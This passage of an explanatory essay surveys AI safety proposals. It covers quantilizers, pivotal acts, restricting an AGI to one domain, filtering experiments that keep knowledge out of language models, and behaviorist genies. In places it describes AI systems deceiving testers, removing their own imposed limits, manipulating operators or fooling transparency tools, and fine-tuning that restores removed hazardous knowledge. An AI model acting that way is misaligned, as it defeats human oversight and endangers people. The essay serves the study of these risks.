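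$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

except that an action on the boundary gets only part of its share.

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$, and this leads directly to a safety guarantee. Let $c(a) \geq 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does and $U$ fails to count. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

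The expected hidden harm is at most $1/q$ times what the base distribution would cause, so at most 10 times as much when $q = 0.1$ and 100 times as much when $q = 0.01$.

The quantilizer's designer doesn't need to know what $c$ is, as long as ordinary behavior very rarely goes badly wrong, whatever the reason. The user of the Outcome Pump, by contrast, had to think of every way a rescue could go wrong, but failed to do so.

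MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a trading program that makes money without regard to whether it crashes the market. Suppose the most profitable plan would cause a crash, and human traders would choose it once in ten million decisions. A maximizer would choose it every time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would choose it at most once in 100,000 decisions, and its decisions would still be as good as the best 1% of human decisions.

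Ryan Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, explains why no other rule gives a better guarantee than quantilization. In his argument, an opponent sees the rule and then decides where to put the hidden harm, subject only to a limit on the average harm under the base distribution. The opponent will put all of it on the action whose probability the rule has raised the most. A maximizer is the worst case because it puts all its weight on a single action. A program that maximizes the score minus a penalty for unusual actions also tends to settle on one action, so it has the same weakness. If the designer caps how far any action's probability may rise, a quantilizer achieves the highest expected $U$, because it raises the best-scoring actions to the cap and drops the rest.

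Quantilizers also partly solve the problem of the system that builds a maximizer. Maximizing is a very good way to reach a threshold, but it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the base distribution assigns a very low probability to handing the job to a maximizer, the quantilizer will rarely do it. This protection has the same limit as a quantilizer's other protections. If one person in a thousand would hand the job to a powerful optimizer, and doing so gets the best score, a quantilizer with $q = 10^{-3}$ will do it every time.

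The guarantee holds only if hidden effects are harmful or neutral. Carey shows that if the harm any action can do is capped at a known, tolerable level, a designer may do better by simply maximizing. If hidden effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, low average harm no longer means that large harms are rare, because the vast hidden good and vast hidden harm done by ordinary actions might nearly cancel. A quantilizer could then keep the harmful actions and drop the good ones, so only exact imitation has any guarantee. Carey thought this second case was the right model for a fully general, autonomous job, where actions have complicated long-term effects. He thought Taylor's assumption might suit some narrower tasks and left open whether any of those could be pivotal.

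### Tasks that nobody has performed

A pivotal act is by definition something that people have not managed to do. Suppose that the plans that would succeed have a combined probability of $10^{-9}$ under the base distribution, so that a person would hit on one of them once in a billion attempts. Suppose also that $U$ correctly ranks these plans above all others. With $q = 10^{-3}$, the quantilizer picks one of them with probability

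$$\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-3}} = 10^{-6},$$

or about once in a million tries. To make success likely, the designer has to lower $q$ to about $10^{-9}$, and the guarantee then allows a billion times as much hidden harm as the base distribution would cause.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how rare disasters are to begin with. Suppose that a person would choose a disastrous plan once in a trillion attempts, which is a thousand times rarer than success:

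| $q$ | Factor in the guarantee | Chance of success | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 1 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |
| $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1 million | 1 in a thousand | 1 in a million |
| $10^{-9}$ | 1 billion | nearly certain | 1 in a thousand |

The chance of success and the limit on the chance of disaster both rise as $q$ falls. When success is nearly certain, that limit equals the ratio of disasters to successes in the base distribution. If disastrous plans are as common as successful ones, the limit is 1 and the guarantee is empty. For a task that nobody has performed, there is no record from which to estimate how common either kind of plan is.

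Repeated attempts don't help. A quantilizer with $q = 10^{-3}$ needs about a million tries for one success, and each try may do 1,000 times the usual harm, so the total may again come to a billion times the harm of one ordinary attempt. This assumes that the system carries out every failed plan.

Dividing the task into smaller steps doesn't help by itself either. Suppose the job has nine steps, each of which a person would get right one time in ten. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ at every step would succeed nearly every time. But each step can make a given choice ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of nine choices can become $10^9$ times as likely as it would be from a person. A hundred actions that are each in the top 1% add up to behavior that no person would show. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers handle repeated games badly, among other situations. Division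 does let people inspect the work between steps. If harmful steps are easy to recognize, reviewers who catch nine in ten would cancel the tenfold increase at each step, but they would miss harm that builds up over several innocent-looking steps.

Another problem is obtaining the base distribution, since nobody can write down the probability of everything a person might do. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn (2022) suggests using a language model trained on human writing. The builder asks it to describe how a good person would accomplish the task, samples about $1/q$ answers and keeps the best. A single sample should be about as safe and useful as a plan from a randomly chosen good person.

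With many samples, the winning answer is more likely to imitate somebody unusually capable, such as a brilliant biologist on their best day. It may also imitate something that isn't human, such as a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist. Sampling takes a lot of compute too, because a billion complete plans give only about 30 bits of selection. Jermyn concluded that a quantilizer becomes more useful than the language model it samples from only to the extent that it becomes more dangerous, and that developers would probably get more from a bigger model with longer training. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer, on jobs that need little selection, than systems that don't imitate people. The commenter worried more about unsafe training data than about the safety lost through selection. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical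 tool than a practical design.

The quantilizer shows that the least-capability rule can work well on jobs that people already do, where a designer wants results a little better than usual. A quantilizer can cap the harm from a selective search without a list of everything that might go wrong. But a task like uploading a brain requires extreme selection, which makes the cap too loose to rely on unless disasters are far rarer than successes.

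### How much capability is enough

Nobody can say in advance how capable a system must be to carry out a pivotal act, so the builders could start with a weak system and strengthen it in small steps until it can do the job. With a quantilizer, they could begin at $q = 0.1$ and divide by ten each time, overshooting the required value by at most a factor of ten. A learned system has no equivalent setting, but they could increase its training or computing time a little at a time.

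For this to be safe, failed attempts have to be harmless, and each system has to be a good guide to the next. Yudkowsky denies in *AGI Ruin* that weaker systems are a good guide, because a more intelligent system has new options and some problems appear only when it has them. One such problem is a system that behaves well in tests to deceive its programmers. If deception appears about as early as the average problem, roughly half of all the problems will first appear after it, when the builders can no longer take good behavior at face value.

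Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that the builders have to get alignment right on the first try that could be fatal, but he disagrees that they can learn little from earlier experiments. He thinks researchers can study deceptive behavior in advance. If they can't solve it, alignment fails anyway, and if they can, they can then study the problems that deception would have concealed. He also warns that experiments won't force anyone to solve alignment, because companies can build valuable products without doing so.

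A sudden jump in capability would make the method of small steps ineffective, since one more step might take a system from useless to dangerous. Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps, partly because human abilities surpassed those of other primates so quickly. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky applies this analogy poorly. He expects AI systems to improve AI by doing research much as people do, and to get better at it gradually as developers continue to train them.

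Gradual progress would help, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose capability rises smoothly on a scale from 0 to 100, a system becomes dangerous at 60, and it becomes able to carry out a pivotal act at 80. To reach 80, the builders must pass through 60, however small their steps are. The least-capability rule can give them a system that is too weak to be dangerous only if a system becomes able to carry out a pivotal act before it becomes dangerous.

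### Are there weak pivotal acts?

Yudkowsky argues that AGI doesn't become useful enough for a pivotal act before it becomes dangerous. A pivotal act has to stop other developers who don't want to be stopped and who are about as capable as the group trying to stop them. If that group could do this without AGI, it could do it now. The AGI must therefore do something that its builders can't do and are not close to working out. He claims that no system able to do this is safe merely because it is weak. A sponge is safe, he points out, but building one doesn't prevent the next company from destroying the world six months later. He also dismisses a proposal to have GPT-4 post well-informed arguments on Twitter to improve public debate.

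Yudkowsky also argues that developers can't train an AGI to build nanotechnology or burn all GPUs by letting it fail a million times, as they can with tasks where failures cost little. A million failed attempts at nanotechnology would cost too much, and people would notice the first attempt to burn all GPUs. The system's skill and good behavior therefore both have to carry over to situations far from anything it practiced. He compares an AGI carrying out a pivotal act to a nuclear core that melts down unless its designers have actively given it the properties that prevent this.

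He says he would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks the field is not on course to build one.

If he is right, the minimality principle still ranks plans correctly, because among plans that work, a less dangerous one is better. But even the least capable system that suffices would be able to kill everyone, so the builders would need other safeguards that work. Part of his evidence is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and found none. This evidence is modest because few people have looked, though his point about evenly matched rivals gives some reason to expect the search to fail.

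Christiano argues that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger from unaligned AI in several ways, without any single act having to be enough. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is risky, and use up resources that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. He expects systems that help with research to arrive well before systems that can overpower humanity. He argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly accelerate alignment research.

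Christiano also expects the first systems that transform the world to do large projects by combining many smaller tasks, each with quick feedback, and with a lot of human involvement at first. Yudkowsky's argument about a million failed attempts would then apply much less, because the system could practice the parts. Christiano adds that in almost every field, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. This matters for the nine-step calculation above, where the reviewers have to recognize a harmful step. Christiano acknowledges that most of his points are assertions and that faster research doesn't guarantee a solution. People who failed to solve alignment may also not be good judges of an AI's solution.

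Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about politics. Christiano points out that enough power to restrict everyone's computers would also be enough to dictate a new world order, and that existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He gives ordinary influence on policy a better chance of succeeding than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. Under this approach, the AI would help produce evidence that others can check, and people would do the persuading. The AI would need to do much less thinking of a dangerous kind than in the plan where an AGI persuades the ministers, so the minimality principle would favor this approach if it were enough. Yudkowsky objects that it wouldn't be, since another developer could still go ahead.

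A later essay, *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, takes a position between them. It proposes the term "AI defense system" in place of "pivotal act", because the form a realistic defense would take is still uncertain. It keeps Yudkowsky's requirement that somebody align an AI capable enough to be part of that defense. The level of capability needed would depend on how much other developers and governments do for themselves. A group that deliberately uses a weaker system also risks falling behind its rivals, so the rule is harder to follow in a closer race.

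## Restricting thought to the task's domain

A group in a close race may be unable to use a weaker AGI, but it could limit the subjects a strong one thinks about. An AGI built to design the brain scanner might be far better than any person at chemistry and optics, yet know almost nothing about computer security, politics or the people who read its designs.

To design the scanner, the system would first learn only molecular engineering, optics, and enough about brain tissue to know what the device has to measure. It would then keep these subjects apart while it works, so that when it designs the arm that grips a molecule, it uses its knowledge of molecular engineering but not of tissue. The dath ilan list has nearly the same example, in which a system designing the head of a molecular manipulator should not be reasoning about its operators.

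Some problems can't be solved within one subject. For example, the arm might heat up and damage the tissue in a way that molecular engineering alone can't fix. The system would then have to stop and request a search that combined molecular engineering with a second subject. The operators would see which subjects it wanted to combine and why, and they could refuse. If they agreed, Yudkowsky would also have them check the result before the system continued.

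The number of requests the operators must review depends on how finely the builders divide the subjects. If a project needs 10,000 searches and 1% of them cross a boundary, the operators have 100 requests, which they could review carefully. If the subjects are so narrow that 30% of searches cross a boundary, they have 3,000, and will probably start approving them without much thought.

### Why searching across subjects is dangerous

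Suppose that to pass a test, the scanner must image a piece of tissue with fewer than one error per million cells. If the AGI searches for plans only within molecular engineering, improving the scanner is more or less the only way to pass. If the search also covers software, it can find a plan to change the program that counts the errors. If it covers psychology, it can find a plan to convince the technician that the limit is too strict. All three plans get the same score, and the last two probably take less work.

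The number of combinations a plan could draw on also grows quickly with the number of subjects. An AGI that knows 20 subjects can combine them in 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A chemist can review a plan that uses only chemistry, but few people could find the flaw in a plan that combines chemistry with software and contract law. Builders could try to ban the bad plans one at a time, but like the user of the Outcome Pump, they would probably keep missing some.

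A general system is hard to restrict to one domain. Yudkowsky points out that an AGI would have a general ability to learn, rather than separate handmade modules for subjects like cars and planes that a designer could set to different strengths. Whatever made it good at understanding molecules would probably also make it good at understanding government ministers, if it ever studied them. The builders therefore have to control what it studies and where it searches.

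### Lists of permitted subjects

Yudkowsky prefers to whitelist the subjects an AGI may think about, allowing only what somebody has approved. The alternative is a blacklist, which forbids dangerous subjects such as psychology, politics and computer security and allows everything else. The difference matters most for things that nobody foresaw. Few builders would think to forbid knowledge of a night guard's habits, so an AGI with a blacklist could study them, while a whitelist for molecular engineering would exclude them.

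Omissions are also easier to notice in a whitelist than in a blacklist. If a whitelist omits something the AGI needs, such as how much glass expands as it warms, the work stalls and the builders can add it. Something dangerous left off a blacklist may go unnoticed, because the work continues and may even go better than expected.

Nobody can list every fact that belongs to molecular engineering, so the AGI would have to learn the boundary from examples. A learning system might find a simple rule that fits its examples but also allows many things unlike them. Yudkowsky wants a rule that is simple and also fits tightly around the approved examples. If those examples are 3, 5, 13 and 19, "all primes between 3 and 19" fits more tightly than "all odd numbers". With such a rule, an AGI that has seen 20 burritos would make a 21st much like them, and nobody would have to remember to label a poisonous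 burrito as bad.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* claims only that a genie is closer to being safe if it produces normal results in normal ways. A tight boundary around the examples could also hinder new work, since a working brain scanner may depend on chemistry unlike any of them.

### Inferring what nobody taught

An AGI may work out an excluded fact from the facts it is allowed to know. Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* describes an AI that is very good at predicting everything except what is in your basement, which it does not model or try to find out. But the contents of the basement may add to the electricity bill, make a humming noise and account for some of the deliveries to the house. A system that tries to predict the bill as accurately as possible may develop an internal quantity that rises and falls with the power used by a freezer in the basement. That quantity would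 function as a model of the basement, even though nobody would label it one.

Keeping a system ignorant of a single fact is even harder in mathematics. Another problem posed on Arbital is how to build an excellent mathematician that never knows or cares whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so a standard check shows that it is divisible by 3. The mathematician would have to avoid this check whenever it saw the number. It would also have to be careful when multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1, which equals 333.

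When Arbital published the page, nobody had investigated how to build such an exclusion so that a self-modifying AI would choose to keep it. The page is optimistic in one respect, which is that a partial exclusion may be enough for the builders' purpose in practice. They don't need perfect ignorance of the basement combined with perfect knowledge of everything else. An AI that knows the basement exists and uses some electricity might be ignorant enough.

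Builders could try to enforce partial ignorance by training a second neural network to extract the forbidden information from the first network's internal activity, while training the first network to prevent this. They could also allow the first network a crude model of the forbidden subject and penalize only knowledge beyond that. For example, an AGI doing chemistry in a sealed box could have a rough model of the room outside.

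The second network must be given a specific target to detect, so in this form the method is a blacklist. A whitelist would have to penalize all knowledge except what bears on the approved subject, and the builders could easily make that exception too broad or too narrow. The penalty also doesn't rule out outside knowledge. If knowing about the room would improve the AGI's performance enough to outweigh the penalty, training would still push it to learn about the room.

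*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) proposes starting with a system that has almost no knowledge. MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest full description of something. Drexler assumes that AI systems can already build better AI systems, though their builders can't understand what is inside them. The builders ask such a system for the most compact program that can still learn in general. Most knowledge should drop out, because it takes up space and the program doesn't need it to learn. The builders then teach each copy of the program one specialty and measure everything they put in, which Drexler calls knowledge metering.

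Withholding information works best for facts that nobody could guess. However intelligent a system is, it can't derive the vocabulary of Chinese or Klingon without some information about the language, or much chemistry without physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. Drexler admits that if a system has samples of informal knowledge about the world, it may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" how much it could infer.

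The jobs may also contain information about the outside world, so Drexler would restart the specialist from a saved copy after each one to keep it from accumulating what it learns. He would also have it receive problems and return answers in a fixed format, such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications. His examples of useful specialists include a theorem prover and a designer of hypersonic aircraft.

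A specialist usually solves only part of a problem, so people will want to connect several of them. Drexler warns that specialists that are safe separately could be risky in combination, much as a company can do things that none of its employees could do alone. His later report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), treats general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services. If that is a good description, restricting each service doesn't necessarily restrict what the collection can do.

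A capable system might also remove an exclusion on its own. One subject that Yudkowsky wants to exclude is hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, because an AGI that imagined one in enough detail might give in to the threats it expected that superintelligence to make. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes a hypothetical AGI with this exclusion that reads *True Names*, a Vernor Vinge story in which hackers hunt an opponent who may not be from Earth. The AGI notices that it can't think about a certain subject and suspects that hostile aliens posing as its human makers put the block there. Because it cares about its real makers, it feels obliged to remove the block and check.

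The essay acknowledges that this is a single scenario, open to obvious objections. The most natural objection is that an AGI designing a scanner has no reason to read science fiction, and a whitelist wouldn't include any. The essay replies that an AI with such restricted reading is a poor test of methods meant for later, less restricted AIs. This is a fair complaint about a practice run, but it has less force against a task-directed AGI, whose builders want one result from it and don't need it to resemble its successors.

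### STEM AI

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, describes STEM AI, a plan for applying domain restriction to machine learning. The builders train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They also use transparency tools, which examine what happens inside a neural network, to check that the system isn't thinking about anything else. Hubinger's main reason for the restriction is that a system with no detailed models of people should be much worse at tricking them.

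Hubinger judges each of his eleven proposals on four criteria. Outer alignment is whether people would like a system that pursued its training objective, and inner alignment is whether training would produce a system that pursues that objective. Training competitiveness is whether a group with a reasonable lead could train the system this way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want AGI to do.

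Hubinger thinks STEM AI probably fails on outer alignment. The best possible solver of technical problems would have reasons to come into conflict with people, since more computers and energy would help it solve more problems. The plan's safety therefore depends on whether the builders can keep the trained system from becoming that kind of optimizer. Hubinger thinks leaving out human models could make this significantly easier, partly because a system that models agents may be more likely to become one. In that case, STEM AI could still be aligned overall.

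The inner alignment problem is that a system which thinks only about its permitted subjects could still build another system that thinks about other subjects. A learning algorithm is mathematics, so a STEM AI might design one without leaving its domain, and no check on its thinking would find anything wrong. If someone then runs the algorithm on ordinary data, it can learn about people, money and computer networks.

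Hubinger sees two possible remedies and isn't sure which is right. The builders could try to prevent the network from developing any internal search for ways to achieve a goal. Or they could make sure that any such search is myopic, meaning that it judges an output by a fixed standard and not by what the output will later cause. Both remedies depend on the transparency tools, and elsewhere in the overview he doubts that such tools would be reliable against a deceptive system trying to fool them.

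Hubinger left open whether the plan was competitive to train. In 2020, machine learning had made progress on proving theorems and predicting how proteins fold, but nobody knew whether it would improve as fast on hard technical problems as it did on language. Performance was one of the plan's biggest weaknesses, because a system confined to technical subjects can't do most of the jobs people want done. But Hubinger added that technical work might be enough, because curing major diseases or developing nanotechnology could be worth more than anything another kind of AI would provide, and could give the system's owners a large enough lead to invest heavily in aligning other systems.

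STEM AI is a poor choice, however, if people want their first advanced AI to help align the second. According to Hubinger, it is the only one of the eleven proposals that can't do alignment work at all, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them, which STEM AI avoids for safety. It could therefore leave the world worse off by producing technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without any progress on making it safe. One partial answer is to give it technical work that might help alignment indirectly, such as whole brain emulation, which is also the purpose of the scanner. Hubinger found it quite unclear whether this would be possible or would help.

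Another proposal on his list is to train an agent for one kind of problem and teach it to halt when it meets a situation too different from its training. This avoids having to define the domain in words, but the agent still has to recognize when it has left the domain.

### Keeping knowledge out of language models

Researchers have begun to test whether developers can keep knowledge of a subject out of a trained model. Most of them want to stop people from using AI to make weapons, but their methods also apply to restricting an AI to one domain. The simplest method is to remove text about the subject from the training data.

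In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), aiming for models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a public set of questions on subjects such as virology as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous facts. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a second model to review the flagged documents in the last stage and restored many of them. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

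The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when they evaluated each possible answer separately. They did better when given all the choices together, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in abilities unrelated to biology.

In a similar experiment at Anthropic, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This reduced the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by about a third and preserved its useful abilities. The result is encouraging, but the remaining two thirds of the advantage shows that filtering didn't remove all of the model's knowledge of the subject.

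Removing a domain from training data is difficult because a document about one subject can contain knowledge of another. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from sentences quoted in a few of its English training pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model could read these tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In another, the researchers replaced them with a blank marker.

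The second version worked best. A model trained on unfiltered text could have matched the largest filtered model at predicting medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead, it would have needed about one thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology, which borders on medicine, but had no visible effect on other subjects. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

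Rathi and Radford also found that a model can recognize a subject it knows little about. After further training to refuse medical questions, their token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and it still answered ordinary questions. It probably only had to notice that the words were unfamiliar. But filtered models had trouble telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. An AGI with the same limitation might recognize when to ask permission to leave its domain, but be unable to tell its operators much about the subject it would be entering.

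Builders can also train a model to learn the unwanted subject in one part of its network and then delete that part. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of a network for this. They aimed to remove biology from their larger model, which had 254 million parameters. When the model trained on an article labeled as biology, only the reserved part changed. When it trained on an article they were sure was about something else, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. Most articles had no firm label and could change the whole network. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

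This method tolerates labeling mistakes. Once the reserved part begins to specialize, unlabeled text on the unwanted subject mostly changes that part. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. This leakage fell as the models grew, though the largest in this comparison was still tiny.

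In the biology experiment, the method reduced general knowledge by about as much as training with 5% or 6% less computing would. It removed more biology than a filter that also cut chemistry, medicine and earth science, and kept more of those neighboring subjects. Shilov and colleagues note that one training run can produce two models, one with the subject and one without. The operators of a restricted AGI could keep the fuller version for approved work across subjects, but they would then have the less restricted system they had tried to avoid.

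It may even be possible to find such a part in a model that nobody designed to have one. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some capabilities depend on particular attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, and that removing those heads damages those capabilities. This partly qualifies Yudkowsky's remark about cars and planes, since training may produce something like a module on its own. But the researchers removed heads to locate capabilities, not to remove knowledge reliably.

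### How easily the knowledge comes back

A model that relearns a subject from very little new text probably still had most of the knowledge. Researchers test for this by fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model some further training, in this case on the missing subject. For comparison, they take an ordinary model and use other methods to suppress its knowledge after training. Such a model usually recovers quickly. The table shows how much more fine-tuning the other models withstood before they caught up or the test ended:

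| Model and missing subject | How the builders kept it out | Fine-tuning withstood, as a multiple of the comparison model's |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters, biological threats | Removed documents | More than 10 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, medicine | Removed documents | 1.5 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, medicine | Showed medical tokens but did not train on them | 3 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, medicine | Replaced medical tokens with a blank marker | 13 |
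| 254 million parameters, biology | Removed biology articles | 6.5 |
| 254 million parameters, biology | Removed biology and neighboring subjects | 7 |
| 254 million parameters, biology | Confined biology to one part and deleted it | 7 |

The attacks differed between the studies, so the multiples are best compared within one model.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. They acknowledge that this isn't much in absolute terms, and the whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on. Their own attack used an existing set of 24,453 documents, whose creators had spent over $200,000 on that set, others like it and the accompanying tests.

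Filtered models didn't need fine-tuning to answer questions on the removed subject if they could read the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well because they could still use facts supplied to them. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject, prevented this, but no defense withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. An AGI's whitelist would therefore have to cover everything it reads on the job, including search results and messages from its operators, as well as its training text.

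O'Brien and colleagues also tried to reduce a model's knowledge of biological threats by training it on false statements about them. In filtered models, this often raised test scores. They suspect that text which merely sounded like biology made the models better at guessing the answers. The result is a small example of how hard it is to train a model on text about a subject without teaching it something.

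These results are good evidence that developers can keep a body of specialized facts out of a modest language model with little downside. They are weaker evidence for domain restriction as Yudkowsky means it, because the models were far smaller than leading ones and none of the experiments tested whether a very strong reasoner could infer the missing subject from related ones. Filtering worked better on larger models, but larger models may also be better at inferring what was removed.

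Searching every subject for a solution is also a habit rather than a body of facts, so filtering the training data may not remove it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text. If they are right, builders might remove psychology from an AGI's training data and still have a system that uses every other subject it knows to pass its tests.

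### What narrowness costs

The filtering experiments compare models that differ mainly in whether one subject was removed from their training data. A group that builds a system only for its task leaves out much more, and the history of mathematical AI suggests that this can be a serious disadvantage.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind reported that two specialized systems together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

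A year later, Google DeepMind entered a version of Gemini, its general language model. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, and finished within the students' time limit. It solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general-purpose reasoning model, whose proofs were graded by former medalists. Broad training on human writing was no obvious handicap, even though mathematics seems well suited to specialized systems because it is self-contained and a computer can check the answers. That training also removed the need for someone to translate the problems.

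The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the 2024 systems also contained language models, and Google DeepMind had used Gemini to translate about a million practice problems for AlphaProof. It also gave the 2025 Gemini extra training on mathematical reasoning. Still, the comparison suggests that a group limiting its AGI to one subject could fall behind rivals who don't, even within that subject. The specialist keeps one safety advantage, since a proof in Lean can be checked without trusting the system that wrote it, whereas an English proof needs a careful reader.

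Specialized systems have done better at predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. In a 2020 competition, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It had learned from known structures and the sequences of related proteins, and didn't need text about politics or psychology. The task suits a narrow system because it requires a great deal of data that isn't ordinary prose, and because researchers can check a prediction against a measured structure.

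The brain scanner falls between the two cases. Parts of the job resemble predicting protein structure, but there is no collection of working scanners to learn from, and somebody has to work out how the parts fit together. A general model could do that planning and call on specialized models for the parts, as general models can already do with programs like AlphaFold. The group would get the benefits of both kinds of model, but nothing would stop the general model from using the specialized models' answers in a search across every subject it covers.

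## The behaviorist genie: an AI that does not model human minds

A general model also covers the people who work with it, and Yudkowsky thought modeling them was dangerous enough to need its own rule. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines a behaviorist genie as an AI that avoids modeling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. Such a system could be superb at physics and engineering but have only a crude model of the technician who runs its tests.

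Arbital takes the name from B. F. Skinner's behaviorists, psychologists who worked at a time when talking about what went on inside people's minds hurt a scientist's standing. They described what people did and left out what they thought. A behaviorist genie would have to describe people in much the same way. Its model of the technician might contain her working hours, how long she takes to answer an alarm, and which of three buttons she presses after each kind of test result. The genie could schedule a test around her, but it couldn't represent that she is tired or that a certain phrase would persuade her to overlook a failed test.

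A system can end up with a model of a person even if its whitelist of subjects leaves out psychology, because people affect much of what it has to predict, including when the laboratory opens and what its instructions mean. The rule about minds therefore limits which models the system may use whenever a person is involved.

### What the rule should prevent

According to Arbital, the design aims to keep the system from mistreating simulated people, modeling distant superintelligences, manipulating its programmers, or creating minds in its internal processes. It also aims to make it harder for the system to improve itself.

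Simulated people are a concern because the most accurate way to predict a person may be to run a simulation that is itself a person. Yudkowsky's older essay *Nonperson Predicates* compares this with the history of astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets with arrangements of circles that didn't much resemble the solar system. Later ones used gravity to follow a simplified Uranus from moment to moment, so accurately that they could infer Neptune from the remaining errors. An AI that keeps looking for better predictions of people might likewise end up simulating them in detail. If asked, an accurate simulation of Yudkowsky would say it was conscious, for much the same reason that he would. It might not be the same person as Yudkowsky, but if it is a person at all, deleting it when its predictions fail is a kind of killing.

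Bostrom calls this kind of harm mind crime. Arbital's *Mindcrime* points out that it differs from nearly every other worry about alignment because the harm happens inside the computation, even if the machine's outward behavior is perfect. There could also be far more victims than people the AI has met. If an AI tried 1,000 wordings of a request on each of 1,000 guesses about the technician's personality, it would run a million conversations with versions of her.

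An advanced AI might be able to calculate with probabilities over many possible personalities at once, without running any particular one. Yudkowsky replies that this would be very convenient, but that nobody knows whether such a calculation would be conscious too. The problem also arises in ordinary tasks. Arbital's example is reading the directions on a toaster oven, which involves working out what their author meant.

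Minds might also appear in parts of the system that do not predict people. The most efficient program for allocating memory might be a complete agent with a model of itself. According to Arbital, this might be a less serious case if the program could not feel pain. An AI choosing between redesigns of itself might also run and delete a great many conscious versions.

Phil Goetz, commenting on Arbital's account, complained that it switches between "sentient" and "sapient", which mean different things. At least all mammals qualify if the criterion is the ability to feel, while if it is intelligence, an AGI qualifies even when it simulates nobody, and building one at all would be mind crime. The risk remains, but his complaint means that nobody can yet say how simple a model of a person has to be before it is harmless, and the design depends on having an approved class of such models. Arbital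 also lists the option of ignoring the problem for now, on the grounds that even an enormous mind crime is small next to the loss of humanity's entire future.

Yudkowsky's worry about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe goes beyond threats. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* warns that an AI that modeled one closely enough would have a hostile superintelligence running inside it, which might find a way out. A genie is supposed to use only a fraction of its power, but it could contain a smaller mind that has no such restraint.

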